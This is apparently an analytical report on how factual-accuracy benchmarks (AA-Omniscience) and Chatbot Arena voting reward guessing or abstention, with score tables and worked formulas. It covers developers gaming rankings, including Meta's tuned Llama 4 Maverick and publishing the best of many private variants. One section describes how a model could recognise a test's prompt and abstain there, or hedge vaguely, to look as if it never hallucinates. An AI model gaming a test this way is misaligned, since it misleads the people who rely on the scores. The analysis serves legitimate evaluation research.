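Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct:

i/(p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer fully correctly, though it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, according to Artificial Analysis. The difference, 37%, is the share of questions it answered wrongly. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 43% of the questions, so its hallucination rate was 37/43, or 86%. When it lacked the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining.

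With accuracy A and hallucination rate h written as fractions, the share of wrong answers is h(1 − A), and the net score is

100 × [A − h(1 − A)].

Two models can make the same number of errors and have very different hallucination rates. Grok 4 was wrong on about 38% of the questions, about the same share as GPT-5.5, but its hallucination rate was lower, at 64%, because it answered fewer questions correctly and declined more often.

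The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 25, for a rate of 50%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right and 25 wrong, and declines 5. It makes no more errors, but its rate is now 25/30, or 83%.

### The leaders from November 2025 to November 2026

The table gives the leader on each measure at five points in the first year.

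| Date | Net score | Accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate (AA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 5 | Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| 4 March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | Gemini 3 Pro, 56% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 25% |
| 24 April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| 5 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| 1 November 2026 (version 1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

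No model led on two measures at once. In March, Artificial Analysis' summary of its *AA-Omniscience* results listed two older Claude models with a hallucination rate of 0%. Neither appeared in the detailed figures, and one, Claude 4.1 Opus, had been at 48% at launch. The zeros are probably an error, so the table gives the lowest rate in the detailed figures. The leaders were the same on 5 and 16 September.

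The last row isn't comparable with the others. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that no longer separated the models and released the remaining 3,000 as version 1.1. Most models score lower as a result, without having got worse, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, and its net score rose from 43 to 46. Artificial Analysis also updated the grading of several tests, including this one, on 6 August, but this affects comparisons less because scores rose only slightly.

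Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon, a separate model, had an even lower hallucination rate, but its net score was outside the top three, which means its accuracy was below 50%.

Carbon's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 depends on the penalty. Fable got 68% right and about 22% wrong, so it would rank above Carbon if each error subtracted less than about half a point. At L = 3, Carbon would still score about 45 and Fable about 2. Even at L = 9, where a model should answer only if it is more than 90% confident, Carbon would score in the high teens. Without the two-answer check, the four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment scored below zero at both penalties.

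### Weight in the Intelligence Index

Many more people see the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number for each model, than look up a single factual test. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to the index in version 4.0, in the winter of 2025–26. The Decoder reports that the same update added other new tests and dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. Those three give credit only for correct answers, so the update removed some binary scoring from the index as well as adding a penalty for wrong answers.

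However, the index doesn't use the net score. It counts accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) as separate components.

| Index version | Introduced | Accuracy | Non-hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Winter 2025–26 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| 5.0 | Late October 2026 | 10% | 5% | 15% |

The first row comes from VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* and the second from Artificial Analysis (2026). Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, places the move to version 5.0 between 24 October and 1 November. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, the test was still in version 5.0.1 on 24 November, with the same weights. Since version 4.0, the weight of accuracy has grown from 6.25% to 10%, while the weight of the non-hallucination rate has fallen slightly.

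Even so, the index rewards abstention. In the example of 100 questions, a model that guessed on the 40 hard ones got 64 right, and one that declined to answer them got 60. The guesser would have a hallucination rate of 100%. Of the 15 index points that version 5.0 gives to AA-Omniscience, it would earn 6.4 and the abstainer would earn 11. That difference of 4.6 points is large for this index, since the top three models on version 4.0 scored 50, 49 and 48.

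Splitting the score in two also means that a model can lose index points by learning something. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and 37% wrong, and gave no answer or only a partial one to the other 6%. If it had learned the answers to a sixth of the questions in that last group, its accuracy would have risen to 58%, but its hallucination rate would also have risen, from 86% to 88%. Its index score would have fallen slightly under the equal weights of version 4.0 and stayed roughly the same under the later weights. Its net score would have risen by a point, as it should when a model learns something and makes no new errors. If GPT-5.5 had instead learned answers that it used to get wrong, its accuracy, hallucination rate and net score would all have improved.

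### How successive models changed

The figures from 4 March 2026 are a fairer way to compare older and newer models than the changes in which model led the ranking, because every model was tested on the same version. The "wrong" and "neither" columns are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates, and "neither" includes partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate (AA) | Net score |
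|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 8% | 87% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high effort) | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 20% | 30% | 50% | 38% | −11 |
| o3 | 38% | 54% | 8% | 87% | −15 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41% | 49% | 11% | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 (high effort) | 38% | 32% | 30% | 51% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high effort) | 44% | 45% | 11% | 80% | −1 |
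| GPT-5.3 Codex (extra-high effort) | 52% | 42% | 6% | 87% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 46% | 32% | 22% | 60% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | 46% | 33% | 21% | 61% | 14 |

Google's models improved in two different ways. Gemini 3 Pro gained 30 net points over Gemini 2.5 Pro by knowing more, and it abstained even less. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained another 17 points with slightly lower accuracy, because it gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. If Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro knew the same facts, Google had found a way to withhold wrong answers while losing hardly any right ones, a much better result than that of the two-answer check on SimpleQA. But Gemini 3.1 Pro may have known more than its predecessor, in which case its new right answers would have offset some of those it lost by abstaining.

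Both Gemini 4 models are now near the top of the hallucination ranking. Version 1.1 has different questions, so comparing their rates of 11% and 4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% doesn't measure how far the rate has fallen. The new rates do show that Google kept or increased its models' readiness to abstain.

The abstention rate of OpenAI's models has risen and fallen between releases. GPT-4o left half of the questions without a full answer, while o3, a reasoning model, left only 8%. o3 got nearly twice as many right as GPT-4o, but the share of questions answered wrongly also rose, from 30% to 54%. This is what we would expect from the experiments with right-or-wrong training rewards, though the two models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.1 then abstained much more often, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 went back to answering about 90% of questions or more.

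The effort setting explains part of this reversal. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 got 38% right and 38% wrong, which is closer to GPT-5.1's results, but its hallucination rate was still higher, at 61% compared with 51%.

The direction changed again with GPT-6 Astra, whose net score of 44 in September was 24 points above GPT-5.5's in April. Astra was not among the top three for accuracy, so its accuracy was at most about 65%, only 8 points above GPT-5.5's. At least about 15 of the 24 points must therefore have come from fewer wrong answers. Astra's hallucination rate can't have been much above 60%, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5.

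Anthropic's hallucination rate, by contrast, rose. Its models had the three lowest rates when the ranking launched, including 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43, which imply wrong answers on 24% of the questions and a hallucination rate of about 73%. It gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus because it answered far more questions correctly, but it was less likely to abstain on the rest. xAI's rate fell from 64% for Grok 4 to 17% for a version of Grok 4.20.

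### What developers have said about it

Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly that it trained a model to do well on AA-Omniscience. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra included the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which counted AA-Omniscience as one of its ten components, but didn't list the AA-Omniscience score separately.

Artificial Analysis has a business reason to make its results useful at launches. It advertises "AI Launch Support", which offers performance metrics, brand assets and independent validation, and subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter for AI laboratories and other companies (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Laboratories evidently care how they do in its tests, and some of the companies it ranks may be paying customers. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, published by DeepLearning.AI, discloses that DeepLearning.AI's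 founder, Andrew Ng, has invested in Artificial Analysis. None of this is evidence that the scores are biased, and outsiders can check part of the work using the published prompt and sample questions.

The index gave developers a clear reason to care about abstention. The change in AA-Omniscience score from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro added about 2.5 points on version 4.0 of the index, more than the two points by which Gemini 3 Pro had trailed the leader.

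### How a model could score well without knowing more

The simplest way to get a low hallucination rate is to decline almost every question. In September 2026 the lowest rate was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. In March, several models of similar size had answered between 4% and 7% of the questions correctly. If MiniCPM5-1B got 5% right, its hallucination rate would imply about 1% wrong answers and 94% abstentions or partial answers. That is honest behaviour for such a small model, but it makes the model nearly useless as a source of facts.

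The net score gives such a model little credit. A model that declined every question would score zero, compared with 44 for the September leader. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero would have placed fourth at launch. It would still have ranked high in March 2026, when only about 16 of more than 200 listed model versions scored above zero.

Jackson and colleagues suggest reducing the penalty to half a point, which would let more models score above one that never answers. GPT-5's launch score would rise from about −10 to 14. But the confidence above which a model gains by answering would fall from 50% to 33%, so the test would reward some answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. The existing threshold is already low for some subjects the test covers. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average, whether the question is about a software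 version or a medical fact. Artificial Analysis publishes enough figures for a reader to apply a different penalty, but the models would still have answered or abstained under the original prompt.

The Intelligence Index is easier to game by abstaining than the net score is. In version 5.0, a model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would earn all 5 points for non-hallucination. A model with GPT-5.5's April results would earn only slightly more, 6.4 points, with 5.7 for accuracy and 0.7 for non-hallucination. Declining everything would ruin a model's score on the other benchmarks, so the strategy would make sense only if the model could recognise AA-Omniscience and abstain there.

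Its standard prompt would make that possible. A developer who trained a model on the published prompt, even without meaning to game the test, could end up with one whose abstention depends on wording as much as that of Moon's trained models. Asking the same questions in different words, without the sentence that recommends admitting ignorance, would check for this.

A model can also avoid the penalty by answering vaguely. If it is unsure whether the heating value is 24.8 or 25.2, it can reply "25", which the grader should mark as partially correct. In an example from the grading instructions, a model says that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment in philosophy but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader must count this as not attempted. On SimpleQA, a response that named two candidates would have been wrong. AA-Omniscience's rule doesn't penalize this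 kind of honest hedging, and a user may well find two candidates helpful, but a model that hedged every guess could appear never to hallucinate.

Developers could also train on the questions. Artificial Analysis released 600 of the original 6,000 and kept the rest private. When it introduced version 1.1, it compared the public and private scores of 86 models. The correlation was 0.991, and models averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If many developers had trained on the public answers, the public scores should have been higher. One or two developers could have done so without changing the average much, but there is no sign of a widespread problem.

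### Whether the gains carry over

A model that has learned to abstain in general should also make fewer errors on other tests. The best evidence that abstaining can carry over from one test to another comes from two older models, o4-mini and GPT-5 mini. On AA-Omniscience, o4-mini got 25% right and 60% wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 24% right and 41% wrong at high effort, and 22% right and 33% wrong at medium effort. Kalai and colleagues found the same pattern on SimpleQA, where the gap in errors was much larger, perhaps because that test's prompt didn't encourage o4-mini to abstain. OpenAI released both models before AA-Omniscience existed, so neither could have been trained for it.

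Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own test on flagged ChatGPT conversations points the same way, though that test may favour newer models.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency included whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limits.

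Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Chatbots also attributed claims to sources inconsistently, and one abandoned a previously coherent answer.

Most of these errors differ from the ones AA-Omniscience is designed to catch. A model that declines to name an obscure court case has recognised that it doesn't know the answer, whereas one that quotes last year's benefit rate may have good grounds for confidence because the figure was once correct. Rewarding abstention won't prevent that error unless the model also recognises that the figure may have changed. An answer that omits Scotland's rules can be accurate for England and still mislead, and penalising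 wrong dates or raising the confidence threshold wouldn't add the missing caveat.

Full Fact's report can't show whether the gains carry over, because it has no comparable results from before AA-Omniscience and its 22 questions are too few to detect a modest fall in invented facts. Full Fact's earlier work covers other kinds of error, such as Grok misidentifying footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. Performance on a closed-book test of short facts is weak evidence of how well a model interprets video, or how often it invents details in the longer conversations that HalluHard tests. The evidence for carry-over comes mostly from other short factual questions.

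### Did the ranking change the models?

In some cases, the timing is consistent with AA-Omniscience having influenced developers. Google sharply reduced errors with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appeared after AA-Omniscience had entered the index. The low hallucination rates of Grok 4.20 and the improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra also came after that. In each case, the developer had a measurable reward for making its model abstain, which an accuracy ranking would not have provided.

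But the change began before Artificial Analysis launched the test. OpenAI had publicised GPT-5-mini's lower error rate in September 2025, and it released GPT-5.1, which abstained much more often, the week before the launch. Jackson and colleagues based their argument for the new benchmark on Kalai and colleagues' paper from that September. That paper, or customers' complaints about invented facts, could have led developers to train for abstention even without a ranking.

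The ranking also did not affect all developers in the same way. After the test had become part of the index, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 with hallucination rates of about 87% and 86%. Both had higher net scores than GPT-5.1 because they answered more questions correctly. Anthropic's hallucination rate rose over the same period, also alongside large gains in accuracy. From Claude 4.1 Opus to Claude Fable 5.1, the share of right answers rose by 31 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers fell by only 7. Binary scoring would also have rewarded most of that improvement in net score.

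Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best candidate for a model that the ranking changed, because nearly all of its gain came from fewer wrong answers rather than more correct ones. But the scores don't show whether Google trained it for this test or made a broader effort to reduce hallucination. Google could help to settle the question by publishing how its training rewarded abstention and when that changed. Otherwise, outsiders could compare Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on new factual questions with an ordinary prompt. If the newer model still declined far more of the questions it would have got wrong, the change would extend beyond the benchmark, but something other than the ranking could still have caused it.

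## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: rankings by human vote

Chatbot Arena, one of the rankings that developers quote most, has no answer key, so it can't subtract points for wrong answers as AA-Omniscience can. It ranks models by the votes of visitors to its website, who decide for themselves what makes an answer good. If they prefer a confident mistake to "I don't know", the ranking rewards guessing even though nobody designed it to.

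Researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego began collecting votes on Chatbot Arena in April 2023. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and gets side-by-side answers from two models chosen by the site, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, declaring a tie or marking both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, so a voter can't judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they ask for a comparison instead of a score because it is hard to hold so many people to one grading standard.

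Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each model a strength ξ and assumes that model 1 beats model 2 with probability

1/(1 + e^(ξ₂ − ξ₁)).

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. The leaderboard shows them on a scale borrowed from chess, where a model rated R₁ beats one rated R₂ with probability

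1/(1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the ranking, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3 22nd with 1488 for the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. Under the formula, that 39-point gap means voters comparing the two would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon only about 56% of the time, even though 20 other models rank between them.

Anything that changes a few votes in a hundred can therefore move a model many places. In an extreme case, researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two votes from an older set of 57,477 changed the leader. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that in both votes the leader had lost to a much weaker model. Under Bradley-Terry, a loss lowers a model's score most when its opponent is rated far below it. A strong model that declines a question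 can lose in the same way to a weak one that answers.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in early April 2025. One of them, Maverick, took second place on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Simon Willison reported the result in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then corrected his post because he had missed a detail in Meta's announcement. The announcement credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", which was not the model Meta had released.

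In a statement quoted by Willison (2025) on 8 April, LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to optimise for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, with prompts, answers and votes, and promised to update its policies and test the downloadable version. The published answers were longer and more heavily formatted than usual and often contained emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

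The released version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for months, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its benchmark scores, Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports. Meta later acknowledged entering a chatbot optimised for the ranking, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*. The two statements are compatible if Meta considers it legitimate to tune a model to please voters, as many developers might. The objection was that customers couldn't get the model that had earned the rating.

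### Publishing the best of many scores

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. The researchers had records of 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. In a smaller sample collected from the site between January and March 2025, they traced anonymous models to their makers. They found that Meta had been testing 27 unreleased variants, Google 10 and Amazon 7, and they found none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when the separate leaderboard for images was included.

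A developer could test many variants, withdraw the disappointing ones and publish the best score. The researchers disclose in the paper that several of them work for Cohere, which makes competing models and had complained to the Arena about how it was treated.

Picking the best of many scores raises a rating even if all the variants are the same. A developer might, for example, enter ten copies of one model whose true rating is 1300. Each copy faces different voters and opponents, so its measured rating typically misses the true one by about 10 points in either direction. The best of the ten will score about 1315 on average, and the best of 27 copies about 1320.

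Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

How much a developer can gain this way is disputed. In one place the paper says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and finds that it disappears as new votes come in. LMArena adds that the ratings of 1052 and 1069 lie within each other's margins of error. It also says that its testing policy had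 been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for.

The two sides are largely measuring different things. The margins of error don't refute the experiment with identical copies, since random error is what allows picking the best score to raise a rating. But random error can't produce a gain of 100 points from ten variants. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the variants' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. The error for a model with 3,000 votes is about 6 points. Nearly all of such a gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the variants, and that part would persist with new votes.

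LMArena accepts this and sees it as a benefit, because private testing helps developers find their best model. That is a fair defence if voters reward the qualities that make a model better, but if they prefer answers that conceal gaps in a model's knowledge, private testing helps developers find the variant that produces the most convincing ones.

Developers can also train on the data they collect from the site. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not hold for human votes. However, ArenaHard ratings correlate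 closely with the Arena's. After the dispute, the version of the paper accepted by NeurIPS still reports its central count of 27 private variants from one developer.

### How people rate refusals and mistakes

In a 2026 post about factual accuracy, Arena, which runs the site, says that a model can be perfectly factual by declining to say anything informative, but that such responses do poorly in the votes. The post doesn't give a figure for this effect.

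The best numbers come from an experiment outside the Arena. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the United States each read 18 questions with an AI system's responses. Some responses were correct and some contained a deliberate falsehood. In four of the five groups, the system refused to answer two or four questions, with or without a reason. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the average in the group that saw no refusals and the reported gap between true and false answers.

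| Response | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 of 18 questions | 1.4 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 of 18 questions | 1.9 |
| False answer | about 3.0 |
| Correct answer | about 3.8 |

If a refusal scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1, a false answer scores between 0.6 and 0.7. In the notation used for benchmarks, this is an error penalty L of roughly −0.6 or −0.7, a larger reward for errors than WildBench's rubric seems to give. Participants noticed some of the difference in accuracy, rating false answers about 0.8 points out of 5 less accurate than true ones, but they still preferred false answers to refusals.

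The stated reasons were that the system had found too little or conflicting information, so at least these refusals resembled honest abstentions. Giving a reason helped when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were frequent. Refusing also did not lead participants to judge the system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

Several features of the experiment probably made refusals look worse than they would in practice. The participants hadn't asked the questions and lost nothing by believing a false answer. Each refusal was a single sentence, whereas a good abstention might give a partial answer and suggest where to look for the rest. Arena voters also see two answers at once, so a voter who sees a date in one and a mention of conflicting records in the other has a reason to doubt the date.

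Arena voters don't know which model wrote an answer, which puts models that abstain at a particular disadvantage. Someone who uses one chatbot for months can learn that it abstains when it should, and may come to trust its answers more, but an Arena voter can't take that record into account. Voters can also ask about things they don't know, in which case a plausible falsehood may look just like a good answer.

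Other studies that Nahar and colleagues review had similar results for slightly different behaviour. Pasch found a substantial penalty for refusals on ethical grounds, which are not admissions of ignorance. Zheng and colleagues found that people preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal, though explanations helped. Hedging has a milder, or at least different, effect. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a model's answer and less likely to rely on it. That is appropriate when the answer is doubtful, and it doesn't mean that people would vote against the answer.

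The same preferences can enter training through a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people will like and then scores a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. Unlike the right-or-wrong rewards used to train many reasoning models, it can score an abstention lower than a wrong answer. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on users' reactions in real conversations. Because users can be annoyed by justified refusals too, its developers had a language model pick those out. But the instructions count a refusal as justified only if the request was harmful or sensitive. Replying "I am unable to answer" to an ordinary general-knowledge question goes in the same category as a needless refusal, whether or not the model knew the answer, so a reward model built this way cannot learn that abstaining was right.

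### What an abstention might cost

Nobody has published the share of Arena votes that honest abstentions win, but the rating formula can convert an assumed share into a rating gap. If two models were otherwise evenly matched, but one declined 5% of prompts and won only 10% of those contests, it would win 48% overall and be rated 14 points lower. In November 2026, 14 points separated first place from third.

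If the model had guessed on those prompts instead, been wrong every time and won 35% of the votes, it would have fallen only about 5 points behind. A developer who tested both variants privately, with the typical error of 10 points on each rating, would see the guessing variant ahead about three-quarters of the time.

Abstaining on 1% of prompts, however, lowers a model's score by less than 3 points, too little for most tests to detect. The true share for a leading model may well be that low. Arena users ask for code, stories and advice as well as facts, and in about a quarter of text contests Arena found no checkable claim in either answer. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience give a model far more occasions to abstain.

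A model can also leave out a doubtful detail without refusing to answer. Answers in Arena's sample contained five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. A voter who gets four sound claims may not notice that a fifth is missing. Voters could therefore penalize a model for openly admitting ignorance but not for leaving out doubtful claims. However, Arena acknowledges that a long answer full of factual claims can seem thorough and win the vote even if some are wrong, so voting can also favor including doubtful details.

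### Corrections for style and facts

Arena corrects for some of the appeal of length and formatting. Its style adjustment adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula that account for differences in length and in formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the formula attributes that part of their success to length instead of counting it in the models' ratings. Answers like those of the experimental Maverick would benefit less from their length and formatting.

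The adjustment doesn't check whether answers are true. It may help abstentions slightly by reducing the penalty for short replies, but it doesn't correct for voters' annoyance at getting no answer. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying it by default to the leaderboard for models with web search after noticing that style affected those votes differently, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

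Since July 2026, Arena has offered a ranking that directly assesses factual accuracy. Software extracts checkable claims from the answers, search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. If only one answer contains checkable claims, the two answers tie when the claims are true and the answer without claims wins when they are false, so a model can't lose this comparison by abstaining. The combined ranking weights the factual comparison at 25% and votes at 75%.

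That may still be too little to make abstaining the better choice. If the rival's answer is true, a model that abstains and wins 10% of the votes scores roughly 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2. One that answers falsely and wins 35% of the votes scores 0.75 × 0.35, or about 0.26, even if it gets nothing for facts. Under these assumptions, abstaining is better only if the false answer would win less than about 27% of the votes. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that users have to switch the factual ranking on, so a developer who looks at the standard leaderboard lacks even this incentive to abstain.

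After *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena also promised to mark scores as provisional when a developer had privately tested more than ten models in parallel. In September 2025 it introduced a broader rule, which gives any model tested anonymously before release a "preliminary" tag until it has collected enough new votes. This removes most of the gain from lucky scores, but developers can still test several variants and release the one voters like best. In the same month Arena began discarding votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

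Arena now also collects votes from ordinary chats by turning a tenth of them into contests. It discards the contests that users skip, so every remaining vote favours one answer. In these contests, a voter who sees a refusal and an obvious mistake can't mark both as bad, an option on the original screen that would have spared the abstaining model a loss.

By late 2026 the site had become a large business. Arena (2026) claimed more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and annualised revenue of $100 million in June. The site no longer relies on votes alone. A leaderboard for agentic work tracks signals such as how often users have to correct a model, and an Alignment Index launched in October covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and false reports of having finished a task.

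### Whether the ranking makes models guess

Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick for this ranking and entered it in place of the version it released. Singh and colleagues show that several developers tested many variants, and that training on Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts. The claim that such tuning makes models guess is an inference from how people rate refusals. The known differences between the experimental Maverick's answers and those of other models are in length, layout and emoticons, none of which requires a model to claim knowledge it lacks.

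Researchers could test this more directly with the 2,000 contests LMArena published. They could give the same prompts to the released Maverick, count how often each version declined or expressed doubt, and check the factual claims in both sets of answers. If the experimental version had the same knowledge but abstained less and made more false claims, that would link tuning for votes to guessing. Meta would still have to say whether it chose that behaviour or whether it came with the friendlier style.

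Arena compared people's votes for models with the accuracy of the models' claims and found only a weak positive correlation, which gives the inference some support. OpenAI was the only developer whose flagship models had steadily become more factual, yet no OpenAI model was among the ten highest-rated in November 2026. The old Gemini 2.5 series was still the most factual of Google's models in Arena's July analysis, although Gemini 3.1 Pro had abstained far more readily on AA-Omniscience. The newer model's greater tendency to decline obscure questions evidently didn't make its claims in ordinary conversation more accurate.

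The top of the November ranking counts against the strong version of the claim. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in the votes and had the highest net score on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 4 Argon, second in the votes, had the lowest hallucination rate on that test and gave no full answer to about half or more of the questions. Both models may behave differently when a prompt doesn't encourage them to admit ignorance, and Arena users may rarely ask questions as obscure as the test's. Still, Google didn't have to choose between a model that abstains on a factual test and one that voters like.

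## The cost of reasoning longer and searching the web

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess, abstain, or spend more computation on the question. The last option is called test-time compute, and it includes reasoning for longer, answering several times and comparing the answers, and searching the web. All of it costs money, because AI companies charge for the tokens (word fragments) that a model reads and writes, including those in its reasoning. Artificial Analysis lists reasoning tokens as a separate item when it breaks down the cost of an AA-Omniscience question.

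Benchmark competition can raise or lower developers' spending on extra computation, depending on what the computation does. Developers competing on accuracy have a reason to pay for web searches, which can turn wrong answers into right ones. They have no such reason to pay for a check that withholds doubtful answers, because it can't correct a wrong answer and it lowers accuracy whenever it withholds a right one.

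### The price of checking an answer

The consistency check in the four-model experiment took three model calls per question instead of one, two to produce independent answers and a third to judge whether they agreed. Kalai and colleagues spent US$2,778.56 on the whole experiment and attribute the high cost to the models' reasoning on each question. They put 4,326 questions to four models under five prompts, one without a scoring rule and four with different thresholds. If every combination ran in full, they ran the check 86,520 times at about 3.2 cents each, or roughly a cent per call.

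This average is rough because the four models have different prices, the total may include the cost of grading, and judging two answers may cost less than producing them. The check also makes users wait longer. A company can generate both answers at the same time, but it can't compare them until both are finished.

On these figures, the two extra calls add about 2.1 cents per question. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the check removed an average of about 23 wrong answers and 8 right ones per 100 questions across the four models, so each avoided error cost about 9 cents in computation. However, SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard. If the check caught only one error in every 100 ordinary questions, each avoided error would cost more than $2.

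The cost of computation can be added to the earlier calculation of when the check is worth using. Let v be the value of a right answer in cents, and let a wrong answer do L times that much damage. The check is worthwhile when

0.228L − 0.083 > 2.14/v.

| Value of a right answer | Penalty L above which the check pays |
|---|---|
| Any value, if computation is free | 0.4 |
| $1 | 0.5 |
| 10 cents | 1.3 |
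| 1 cent | 9.8 |

The cost of reasoning longer or searching the web hardly matters when a right answer is worth a dollar. If a right answer is worth only a cent, the extra computation is worth its cost only when a wrong answer would do almost ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

A web search can be cheaper. Hugging Face's *Firecrawl (default)*, a search service's entry in a ranking based on news questions, lists 95.3% accuracy and a cost of $5.24 per 1,000 correct answers, or about half a cent per question. That may not include the cost of the language model that reads the search results.

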